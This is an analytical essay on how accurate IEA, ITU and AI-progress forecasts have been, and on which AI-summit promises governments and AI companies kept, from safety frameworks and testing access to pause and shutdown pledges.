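ITU's 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference ended in Doha on 27 November. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the final texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists "universal, meaningful and affordable connectivity" among the agreed priorities, with attention to both the coverage gap and the usage gap, but the list gives no date or target level for it.

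Before the conference, ITU suggested several changes for its next strategic plan, for 2028–2031. It wanted to merge the target on digital divides into the one on universal internet use, and to add technology's environmental harm to the climate target. It also wanted to measure ownership of any mobile phone instead of smartphones. More countries have that figure, but the change would make the target easier to meet because basic phones would count.

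Only authorised ITU users can read the provisional texts from Doha, so outsiders cannot yet check which of these changes the member states accepted, or whether they kept 2030 as the date for universal connectivity. ITU has not announced a new date, so the safest assumption for now is that 2030 still stands.

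## How accurate international bodies' technology forecasts have been

Governments sometimes set a target higher than they expect to reach, so a missed target is weak evidence that they misjudged the technology. Forecasts not meant as goals are a fairer test, and these have been both too high and too low. In 2014 ITU expected too much internet use, and in 2018 it expected too much network coverage in the poorest countries. Its forecast of mobile data traffic for 2025 was about three times the actual figure. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich countries that analyses energy markets, underestimated solar power for many years. Most forecasts of AI have also been too low.

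### Solar power

Every year the IEA publishes its *World Energy Outlook*, which projects energy use and supply decades ahead. It also issues shorter-term reports on renewable energy. The solar figures in both have repeatedly been too low:

| IEA publication | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook, 2009 | 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| World Energy Outlook, 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | 450 to 600 gigawatts added in 2024 |
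| Renewables update, 2021 | 162 gigawatts added in 2022 | 190 to 240 gigawatts added |

The second row comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and the third from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The lower outcomes are from the International Renewable Energy Agency, which counts the power that plants can deliver to the grid. The higher ones are from SolarPower Europe, an industry association that counts the rated power of the panels. The 2018 projection runs to 2035 and could still come true, but only if yearly installations fall by at least 80%.

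Better estimates were sometimes available. The IEA expected 145 gigawatts of new solar in 2021, and PV Tech noted at the time that other analysts expected much more.

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made a widely shared chart comparing the solar projections in successive IEA Outlooks with actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the IEA started each projection from the latest figures and then held yearly installations roughly constant. The following year's projection started from a higher level and was also roughly flat.

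Suppose the world installs 100 gigawatts this year, and installations then grow by 25% a year. A projection that holds installations at 100 gigawatts a year gives 500 gigawatts over the next five years. The world instead adds 1,026, and by the fifth year it is installing 305 gigawatts a year. If growth continues at that rate, an analyst who then holds installations at 305 will be wrong by the same proportion five years later. The error recurs because constant yearly installations make projected capacity rise in a straight line, while actual capacity grows exponentially.

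pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* analysis of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. The analysis found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar, although projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

This contrast suggests that the errors came from the forecasting method rather than general carelessness. World energy consumption grew by 2.6% a year between 1965 and 2013, and at that rate a nearly straight-line projection works well for a decade. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013. A cautious growth assumption can therefore make a solar forecast badly wrong, even though it does little harm in forecasts of oil or total demand.

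### Scenarios that readers take for forecasts

The IEA has answered its critics by saying that none of its scenarios "should be viewed as a forecast", a statement from its 2024 Outlook that Carbon Brief reported in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The agency said it wanted to inform decision-makers about their options, not predict what they would do. Its main scenario assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already stated. If they later add subsidies or stricter climate laws, solar will grow faster than in the scenario, but that would not mean the IEA had made a mistake.

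That defence is reasonable for any one edition but less convincing for a long series of them, because the gap was always in the same direction and the agency could have adjusted for it. Policy also explains only part of the gap. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the IEA acknowledged in 2021 that some of its earlier expectations had been too pessimistic, and that more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without government subsidies. Cheaper panels would have produced that result even if no laws had changed.

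The defence also doesn't cover the agency's renewables reports, which it does call forecasts and which also underestimated growth. The IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by 25% in 2021. In December 2022 it announced its largest upward revision ever, and by then it expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). Some of that increase was due to policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which nobody could have predicted in 2020.

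Scenarios can also mislead because they get old. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its own cost forecasts with the scenarios that research groups submitted for the latest major assessment by the UN's climate panel. For solar, 85% of the scenarios were above the paper's median forecast, compared with the roughly half expected if the two agreed. The match for wind was good. The paper's explanation is that future solar costs depend heavily on the current cost, which falls so fast that a scenario is soon out of date. Comparing the scenarios with another forecast doesn't prove them wrong, but anyone using them today would start from solar costs that are probably too high.

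The IEA warns against reading its scenarios as predictions, but a government that needs a figure for solar capacity in 2035 will probably take it from the main scenario anyway, because the agency offers no equally authoritative figure for that year. The warning would be more useful if it included the size and direction of past errors.

### Mobile data traffic

ITU made the opposite error with mobile data. In 2015 it published ITU's *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (2015), whose title refers to International Mobile Telecommunications, the union's name for 3G and later networks. Regulators use such estimates when they decide how much radio spectrum phone companies will need. China, Ericsson and Nokia each supplied one. The Chinese estimate is the most detailed, with a figure for every year in exabytes, each of which is a billion gigabytes:

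| Year | Forecast, exabytes a month | Ericsson's figure, exabytes a month | Forecast divided by Ericsson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 62 | About 55 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 390 | 164 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 607 | 203 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 938 | 229 (third quarter) | 4.1 |
| 2030 | 5,016 | 515 (forecast for 2031) | About 10 |

The table's 2024 figure is from *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page by ComCom, the Swiss telecommunications regulator, that uses Ericsson's data. The figures for 2025 and 2031 are from Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic outlook*. The 2020 figure is a rough estimate, based on traffic of just over 30 exabytes a month in mid-2019 and growth of around 50% a year after that.

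The table's two columns need to cover the same kinds of traffic. For the end of 2025, Ericsson reports 146 exabytes for phones and other mobile devices, or 203 with fixed wireless access (home broadband over a mobile network) included. The larger total is the fairer match for ITU's forecast, because ITU listed mobile networks replacing fixed lines among the reasons for growth. The forecast in the table also includes traffic between machines. Without machine traffic and home broadband, the comparison for 2025 is 543 exabytes against 146, so the forecast was 3.7 times the actual figure instead of three times.

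Ericsson's figures are estimates too. According to its *Forecast methodology* (2026), the company measures traffic in around 100 networks and scales up to the world total for each December. It also revises its estimates. Its November 2023 report put the total for the end of that year at 160 exabytes, as ComCom noted, but that can't be right if traffic grew by 20% to 25% in 2024 and ended the year at 164 exabytes. Still, an error of 10% or 20% in the measurements hardly matters when the forecast is off by a factor of three.

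#### How the forecast went wrong

The Chinese forecasters had data for 2005 to 2012, when monthly traffic rose from 0.9 to 885 petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte). They fitted a curve to the yearly growth rates, which had fallen from over 300% in 2006 to 48% in 2012, and extended it to 2030. Yet on that curve, traffic grows by 60% in 2021 and 51% in 2030, both faster than in 2012.

This worked very well for the first few years. The forecast for 2020 was only slightly too high, and traffic was still growing by almost 70% a year in late 2019. An official who checked the forecast in 2020 would have had good reason to trust the rest of it. But growth slowed to below 20% in early 2025, then recovered slightly to 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*.

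A simple calculation could have raised doubts in 2015. The forecast for 2030 implies 257 gigabytes a month for each of 17.1 billion subscriptions, or about two subscriptions for every person on Earth. At roughly 3 gigabytes an hour for high-definition video, each subscription would carry almost three hours of video a day, and the average person would watch nearly six hours a day over mobile networks. Sharper screens and new uses could account for part of that traffic, but it is still a lot to assume.

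Both inputs to the calculation were already too high by 2025. The forecasters expected more than 10 billion smartphone subscriptions, but there were about 7.5 billion. They expected each subscription to use 39 gigabytes a month, but the average smartphone used 22. Because they multiplied the two figures, their total was too high by a much larger proportion than either one.

In its contribution to the 2015 report, Ericsson took the limits more seriously. It assumed that smartphone ownership would level off as it approached 100% of the population, and that growth in traffic per device would slow from 30% a year to 15% by 2030. The company insisted that this was "called a scenario, not a forecast", but it was probably the most accurate of the three. ITU concluded that traffic would grow between 10 and 100 times from 2020 to 2030. Nokia's lowest figure was 26 times and China's was about 80, so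 the bottom of the range must have come from Ericsson.

Even tenfold growth, the bottom of ITU's range, now looks slightly too high. It would mean about 550 exabytes a month in 2030, but Ericsson currently forecasts 515 for 2031 and 582 for 2032, so the world would reach that level one or two years late.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. In 2019 Ericsson forecast 213 exabytes for 2025, 5% above the result. The error was this small partly because home broadband grew faster than expected. Phone traffic alone was about 9% below forecast, which the company blamed on devices and services, such as augmented reality, that "did not reach the market or scale as expected". In November 2023 it still expected 563 exabytes in 2029, a level it now expects only in 2032. Ericsson sells network equipment and benefits when phone companies expect more traffic, but its 2015 scenario was the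 lowest of the three, so commercial interest is at best a partial explanation of the overestimates.

### Growth that continues and growth that slows

The solar and traffic forecasts erred in opposite directions, but both depended on when forecasters expected fast growth to end. Each year, the IEA in effect assumed that fast growth in solar would end immediately, while the Chinese forecasters assumed that traffic growth would barely slow for another 15 years.

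Extending solar's past growth in the same way would also have produced an overestimate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if solar kept growing by 42.5% a year and total energy consumption by 2.6%, solar's share of the world's energy would rise from 0.22% to 20% in 2027. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all its energy, so 20% by 2027 is out of reach. The paper presented the figure as an extrapolation to show that solar could matter within a fairly short time, and it was right about that.

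The early part of a growth curve shows very little about where growth will slow. Forecasters can look for a limit, such as the number of people who could own a phone or the hours in a day. Solar was far below any such limit in 2010, while mobile video was closer to one in 2020. Looking for limits would have favoured higher forecasts for solar and lower ones for mobile traffic, though it wouldn't have shown exactly when growth would slow.

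### Electricity for data centres

The IEA also projects how much electricity data centres will use, and AI is a large part of the expected growth. Its projections for 2030 can't be checked yet, but the agency has already changed its outlook once. In January 2024 it estimated that data centres and cryptocurrencies together used 460 terawatt-hours in 2022, and its central case had them using just over 800 in 2026. About 160 of that was for cryptocurrencies, leaving roughly 640 for data centres.

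In April 2025 the agency projected that electricity use by data centres alone would grow from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. That is about 14.7% a year, which implies 415 × 1.147² = 546 terawatt-hours in 2026, about 15% lower than the earlier projection for data centres in that year. A reader comparing the headline figures, 800 for 2026 and 945 for 2030, could easily miss this reduction because only the first figure includes cryptocurrencies.

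The IEA's first revision here was downward, unlike its solar revisions, which were upward, but two projections are too few to show a bias in either direction. The agency was also openly unsure about the longer term, since its cases for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, with the lowest below its central figure for 2030. It gave no probabilities for these cases, which an electricity company needs when deciding whether to build a power station.

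### The pace of AI

International bodies have been even more cautious about AI capabilities. The first International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote for 30 governments and published in January 2025, said that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In a 2026 paper, the OECD described four possible paths to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration. Both publications probably summarized expert disagreement fairly, but no pace of progress could have proved either of them wrong, so their accuracy can't be scored. Officials who wanted a numerical forecast had to use other sources.

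Numbers were available from individual forecasters, surveys and forecasting panels. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of them with 18 months of results, including his own:

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
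| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

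The task lengths in the third row are how long the tasks would take people, and the revenue figures are annual rates. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

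The last row is the most striking. In December 2024, the median researcher in the survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem of that kind, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but it took less than two. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. AI progress ran at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development, although that scenario underestimated revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far. Errors were larger for what AI systems can do than for what the rest of the economy does with them.

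Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread early test scores. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 6% next, but if the score keeps doubling, it will pass 60% after four more rounds. Forecasters who drew flat lines for solar installations made the same mistake.

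One reason to be careful with this evidence is that Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the results support the view he had argued in early 2025, that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. The results also all come from the same 18 months. If AI as a whole advanced faster than people expected in that period, forecasts about maths, programming and revenue would all be too low. These five misses are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting tendency to forecast too low than five misses on unrelated subjects would be.

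Another set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecasters expected 40% and AI systems scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

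The successful FrontierMath forecast shows how much forecasts depend on who is asked. These forecasters' median for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's figure for a year later, and Todd was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel. The exact questions may have differed, but a government would have made quite different plans depending on which group it consulted. Even the more accurate group did not overestimate any of the three results, and its forecasts were 11 points too low on average.

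### Calibration without probabilities

Nobody can measure the calibration of the IEA's solar projections or the Chinese traffic forecast, because they came without probabilities, but their errors can be checked for bias. The evidence of bias is strong for solar, where the errors had the same sign over many editions. It is somewhat weaker than the number of editions suggests, because the 2012 and 2013 Outlooks, for example, covered almost the same future years, so a single surprise, such as a sudden fall in panel prices, would have made both wrong. For mobile traffic, one forecast with a large miss is too little to establish bias.

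A forecast range is also hard to judge without a stated confidence level. ITU's range of 10 to 100 times was extremely wide, yet the outcome will probably fall just below it. That would be a bad failure if ITU had been 95% confident in the range. It seems more likely that ITU was only collecting the estimates it had received, in which case the miss is much weaker evidence about its judgement.

Some researchers do attach probabilities to their forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecast the price of solar panels up to 2025 with three ranges, meant to contain the actual price about 68%, 87% and 95% of the time. The forecast relied on the assumption that total production of panels would keep growing by 32% a year, faster than the IEA and most experts expected. The forecasters would need to apply the method to dozens of technologies to find out whether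 the 68% ranges contain 68% of outcomes, because the price of solar panels is only one outcome.

Todd's forecasts can also be partly checked, because he gave ranges for some of them. Three of five results fell inside their ranges. If he meant these as 80% ranges, four of five would be typical, but a calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. His 7% forecast for the maths problem has a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. But events with a 7% chance happen about once in 14 times, and it would take many such forecasts to tell overconfidence from bad luck.

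International bodies could make this kind of check possible with little extra work. The IEA already publishes several scenarios every year. If it also estimated how likely each one is, readers could score its accuracy after a decade. The obstacle is probably political, because the agency would have to judge how likely its own member governments are to keep their promises.

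## What governments and companies promised at AI summits, and what they delivered

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have made promises at international summits on AI. Most were output commitments or promises about their own conduct, so keeping them depended far less on other people than meeting targets for internet use does. Governments and companies produced most of the reports and institutions they promised. They did less well at keeping promises about conduct, such as promises to let outsiders test a model before release or to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. Outsiders can also seldom see whether a company has kept such a promise.

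| Promise | Promiser | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on AI risks | Governments, Bletchley 2023 | Later summits | Interim version in May 2024, full report in January 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU, Seoul 2024 | No date | First meeting in November 2024 |
| Safety frameworks | 16 companies, Seoul 2024, later 20 | February 2025 | 12 published, 8 did not |
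| Shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries, Seoul 2024 | "Over the coming months" | Still no shared limits in the Paris Call of November 2026 |
| Access for testing before release | Four developers, Bletchley 2023 | No date | Three of the four had not given it by April 2024 |
| No development or deployment if risks stay too high | The same 20 companies | At once | Six frameworks covered both in December 2025; four of the six companies then weakened their pledges |

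### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed its declaration, which warned of serious harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The declaration set no targets, and the promises that can be checked came from accompanying announcements.

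Governments commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. It is the clearest case of the summits delivering what they set out to, although its outlook for AI progress could not be scored. An interim version came out days before the Seoul summit, the full report shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. The task was suited to a deadline because one chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work and no government had to change its behaviour as a result. At the Paris summit, however, the organisers left discussion of the report to "a back room", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

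The summits themselves ran nearly on schedule. At Bletchley, Britain announced that South Korea would co-host a smaller meeting within six months and that France would host a full summit after a year. The Seoul meeting was about three weeks late and the Paris summit about three months late, much shorter delays than the several years for internet targets.

Four large AI developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. Because the agreement set no starting date, the companies could describe this as a delay rather than a refusal. By the end of 2024, about a year after the promise, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models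 from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Some companies have since gone further. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading AI companies, praised OpenAI for its range of outside testing but gave no company better than a C+ for risk assessment. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades.

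### What governments promised in Seoul

Fewer governments signed the main text at the next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, which had signed at Bletchley. The same group signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

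Leaders also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States had announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. The network first met in San Francisco six months after Seoul, and it still exists.

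Governments kept their promise to create these bodies, which was an output commitment, but the bodies' purpose is less settled. All three have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names don't prove that the bodies' work changed, but counting the institutions created wouldn't reveal such a change.

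On the second day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries promised to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. This included agreeing on when a model's abilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. On paper this is also an output commitment, but it was more difficult to fulfil because all 27 governments had to accept the same definition.

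Companies have meanwhile chosen their own definitions, which the Future of Life Institute collected:

- OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack.
- Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in the document it wrote to comply with new laws, while its main policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for much more extreme events.

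An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but not OpenAI's. Shared thresholds were supposed to remove such differences.

### The companies' safety frameworks

The summit promise that is easiest to score came from companies. On the first day in Seoul, 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the text has eight commitments under three broad outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their approach. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it will evaluate and manage severe risks. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025.

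Four more companies joined later, which makes 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, makes it possible to sort all 20:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
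| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

Sixty percent of the signatories kept the promise. Ten of the original 16 companies (63%) kept it, so the late joiners did not change the result much.

Nearly all the companies that published frameworks did so by the deadline or within weeks of it. By March 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, though an earlier version of its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, noted that xAI's was only a draft. The current version of xAI's framework dates from August 2025, so xAI was about six months late if the draft doesn't count.

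The count was 12 in March 2025 and still 12 in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. Its index does not cover the other six companies without one, so the best available count for late 2026 is still 12 of 20.

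When the world missed an internet target, it usually reached it a few years later because ordinary growth continued. A company that misses the deadline for writing its framework can't rely on a similar trend, and it is under less pressure to write one once the summit is over. Planners therefore shouldn't assume that the framework will be only a little late.

Trackers have disagreed about whether Z.ai published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed it as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's 2026 index lists it as unpublished, and METR never listed one for Z.ai. The 2025 entry was probably a mistake.

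The institute's ratings of how far companies have implemented their frameworks are even weaker evidence. In 2025 it rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey response. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and the rating dropped to "in progress". xAI probably did not dismantle its safeguards in between, so the rating seems to depend heavily on whether a company answers the survey and how generously it describes itself.

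None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five companies from other countries are also in the lower two rows of the table, so the failure was not specific to China. Two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. They and Z.ai signed a separate set of commitments written by a research institute under China's industry ministry.

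### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledged that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the frameworks are too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

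The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts reached a similar view of the companies it covers:

| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Framework, last updated | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | April 2026 | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | April 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | April 2026 | C |
| Meta | Yes | April 2026 | C− |
| xAI | Yes | August 2025 | D |
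| Z.ai | Yes | None | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F |

Signing alone made little difference to a company's grade. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet they have the same grade, and Mistral, which signed, is tied for last with DeepSeek, which did not. Companies that published a framework did have better grades, although xAI, which published one, scored only slightly higher than Alibaba, which has none. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal safety group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement.

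The companies kept working on their frameworks, and three of the five in the table updated them in April 2026. The institute links these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for their most advanced models. For those companies, the Seoul promise is gradually becoming a legal duty. This will make it harder to tell how much the promise achieved by itself.

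### Promises to stop

The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments requires each company to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company cannot keep the risk below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company's promise to follow a rule in its own decisions differs from an outcome commitment because the company controls those decisions and cannot blame anyone else for a failure. It also differs from an ordinary output commitment because keeping it doesn't produce a report or institution. Outsiders can check only whether the company wrote the rule down and, much later, whether it followed the rule when doing so was expensive.

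The Seoul commitments cover halting both the development and the release of a model, but many companies did not write down conditions for doing both. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the 20 signatories (30%) had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

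By mid-2026, four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own if they came close to their limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute does not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

The promise the companies made in Seoul has no exception for competition, although they already had competitors in 2024. They make a serious argument that if one of them stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same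 time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

A company can weaken its Seoul pledge without breaking it. It breaks the pledge only if it goes ahead with a model whose risks exceed its own thresholds. Each company sets those thresholds, so it can avoid a formal breach by revising them first. Counting broken pledges would therefore make the companies look better than counting weakened ones.

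There is some evidence of restraint in practice. In the first half of 2026, models reached capability levels that companies considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The suspension therefore relied on a government's legal powers rather than on Anthropic's voluntary caution.

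### Paris and New Delhi

Many more governments signed the statement at the Paris summit of February 2025, but they promised much less. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, France and India, called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The passage that ThePrint quoted contains no commitment that a government could fail to meet. In it, the signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" on safety, development, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, among other subjects.

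The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit declaration. A British spokesperson said the government would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest", according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that Britain more specifically objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not settle concerns about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. Britain therefore apparently stayed out because the statement was too vague, and the United States for the nearly opposite reason that it disliked the statement's direction.

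The largest pledges at the Paris summit were for investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund. Like the pledges to ITU's Partner2Connect programme, these are easy to add up when they are announced but hard to trace afterwards.

The companies' frameworks were due at this summit, but participants had to arrange presentations about them at short notice in hotels around the city. METR and other outside groups counted which companies had delivered. As at the 2003 information society summit, governments made the mistake of setting a deadline and leaving others to find out whether anyone had met it.

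The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026. India organised the work around seven themes that it called chakras. The French safety group CeSIA argued in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") that voluntary principles are bound to be neglected, worked around or ignored. It wanted an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors.

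The record on the Seoul commitments partly supports CeSIA's claim that they were "ignored". Eight companies published no framework, and four of the most important companies weakened their promises to stop. But twelve companies did publish frameworks, most of them before any law required it, so "ignored" is too strong for the promise to publish, which was the easier half of the commitments.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has its own voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes their answers. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, and Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process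 in that summer's summit texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not among them. On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, and the meeting resulted in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

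Six countries and ten companies signed on the day, with the support of four research and civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list stayed open and changed quickly:

| | 9 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
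| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |

The second list is from the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing. The wording also differs between versions. The French and Dutch texts include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text doesn't.

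Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris in 2025, signed this time. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only five of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were on the list of signatories by 10 November. One of the five was Mistral, which in June still had not published the framework it had promised for February 2025.

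The signatories' promises vary a lot in strength:

- **Outside testing.** Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that changes nothing could claim to comply.
- **Shutdown.** Developers commit to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This has no such qualification, but outsiders would find it difficult to check.
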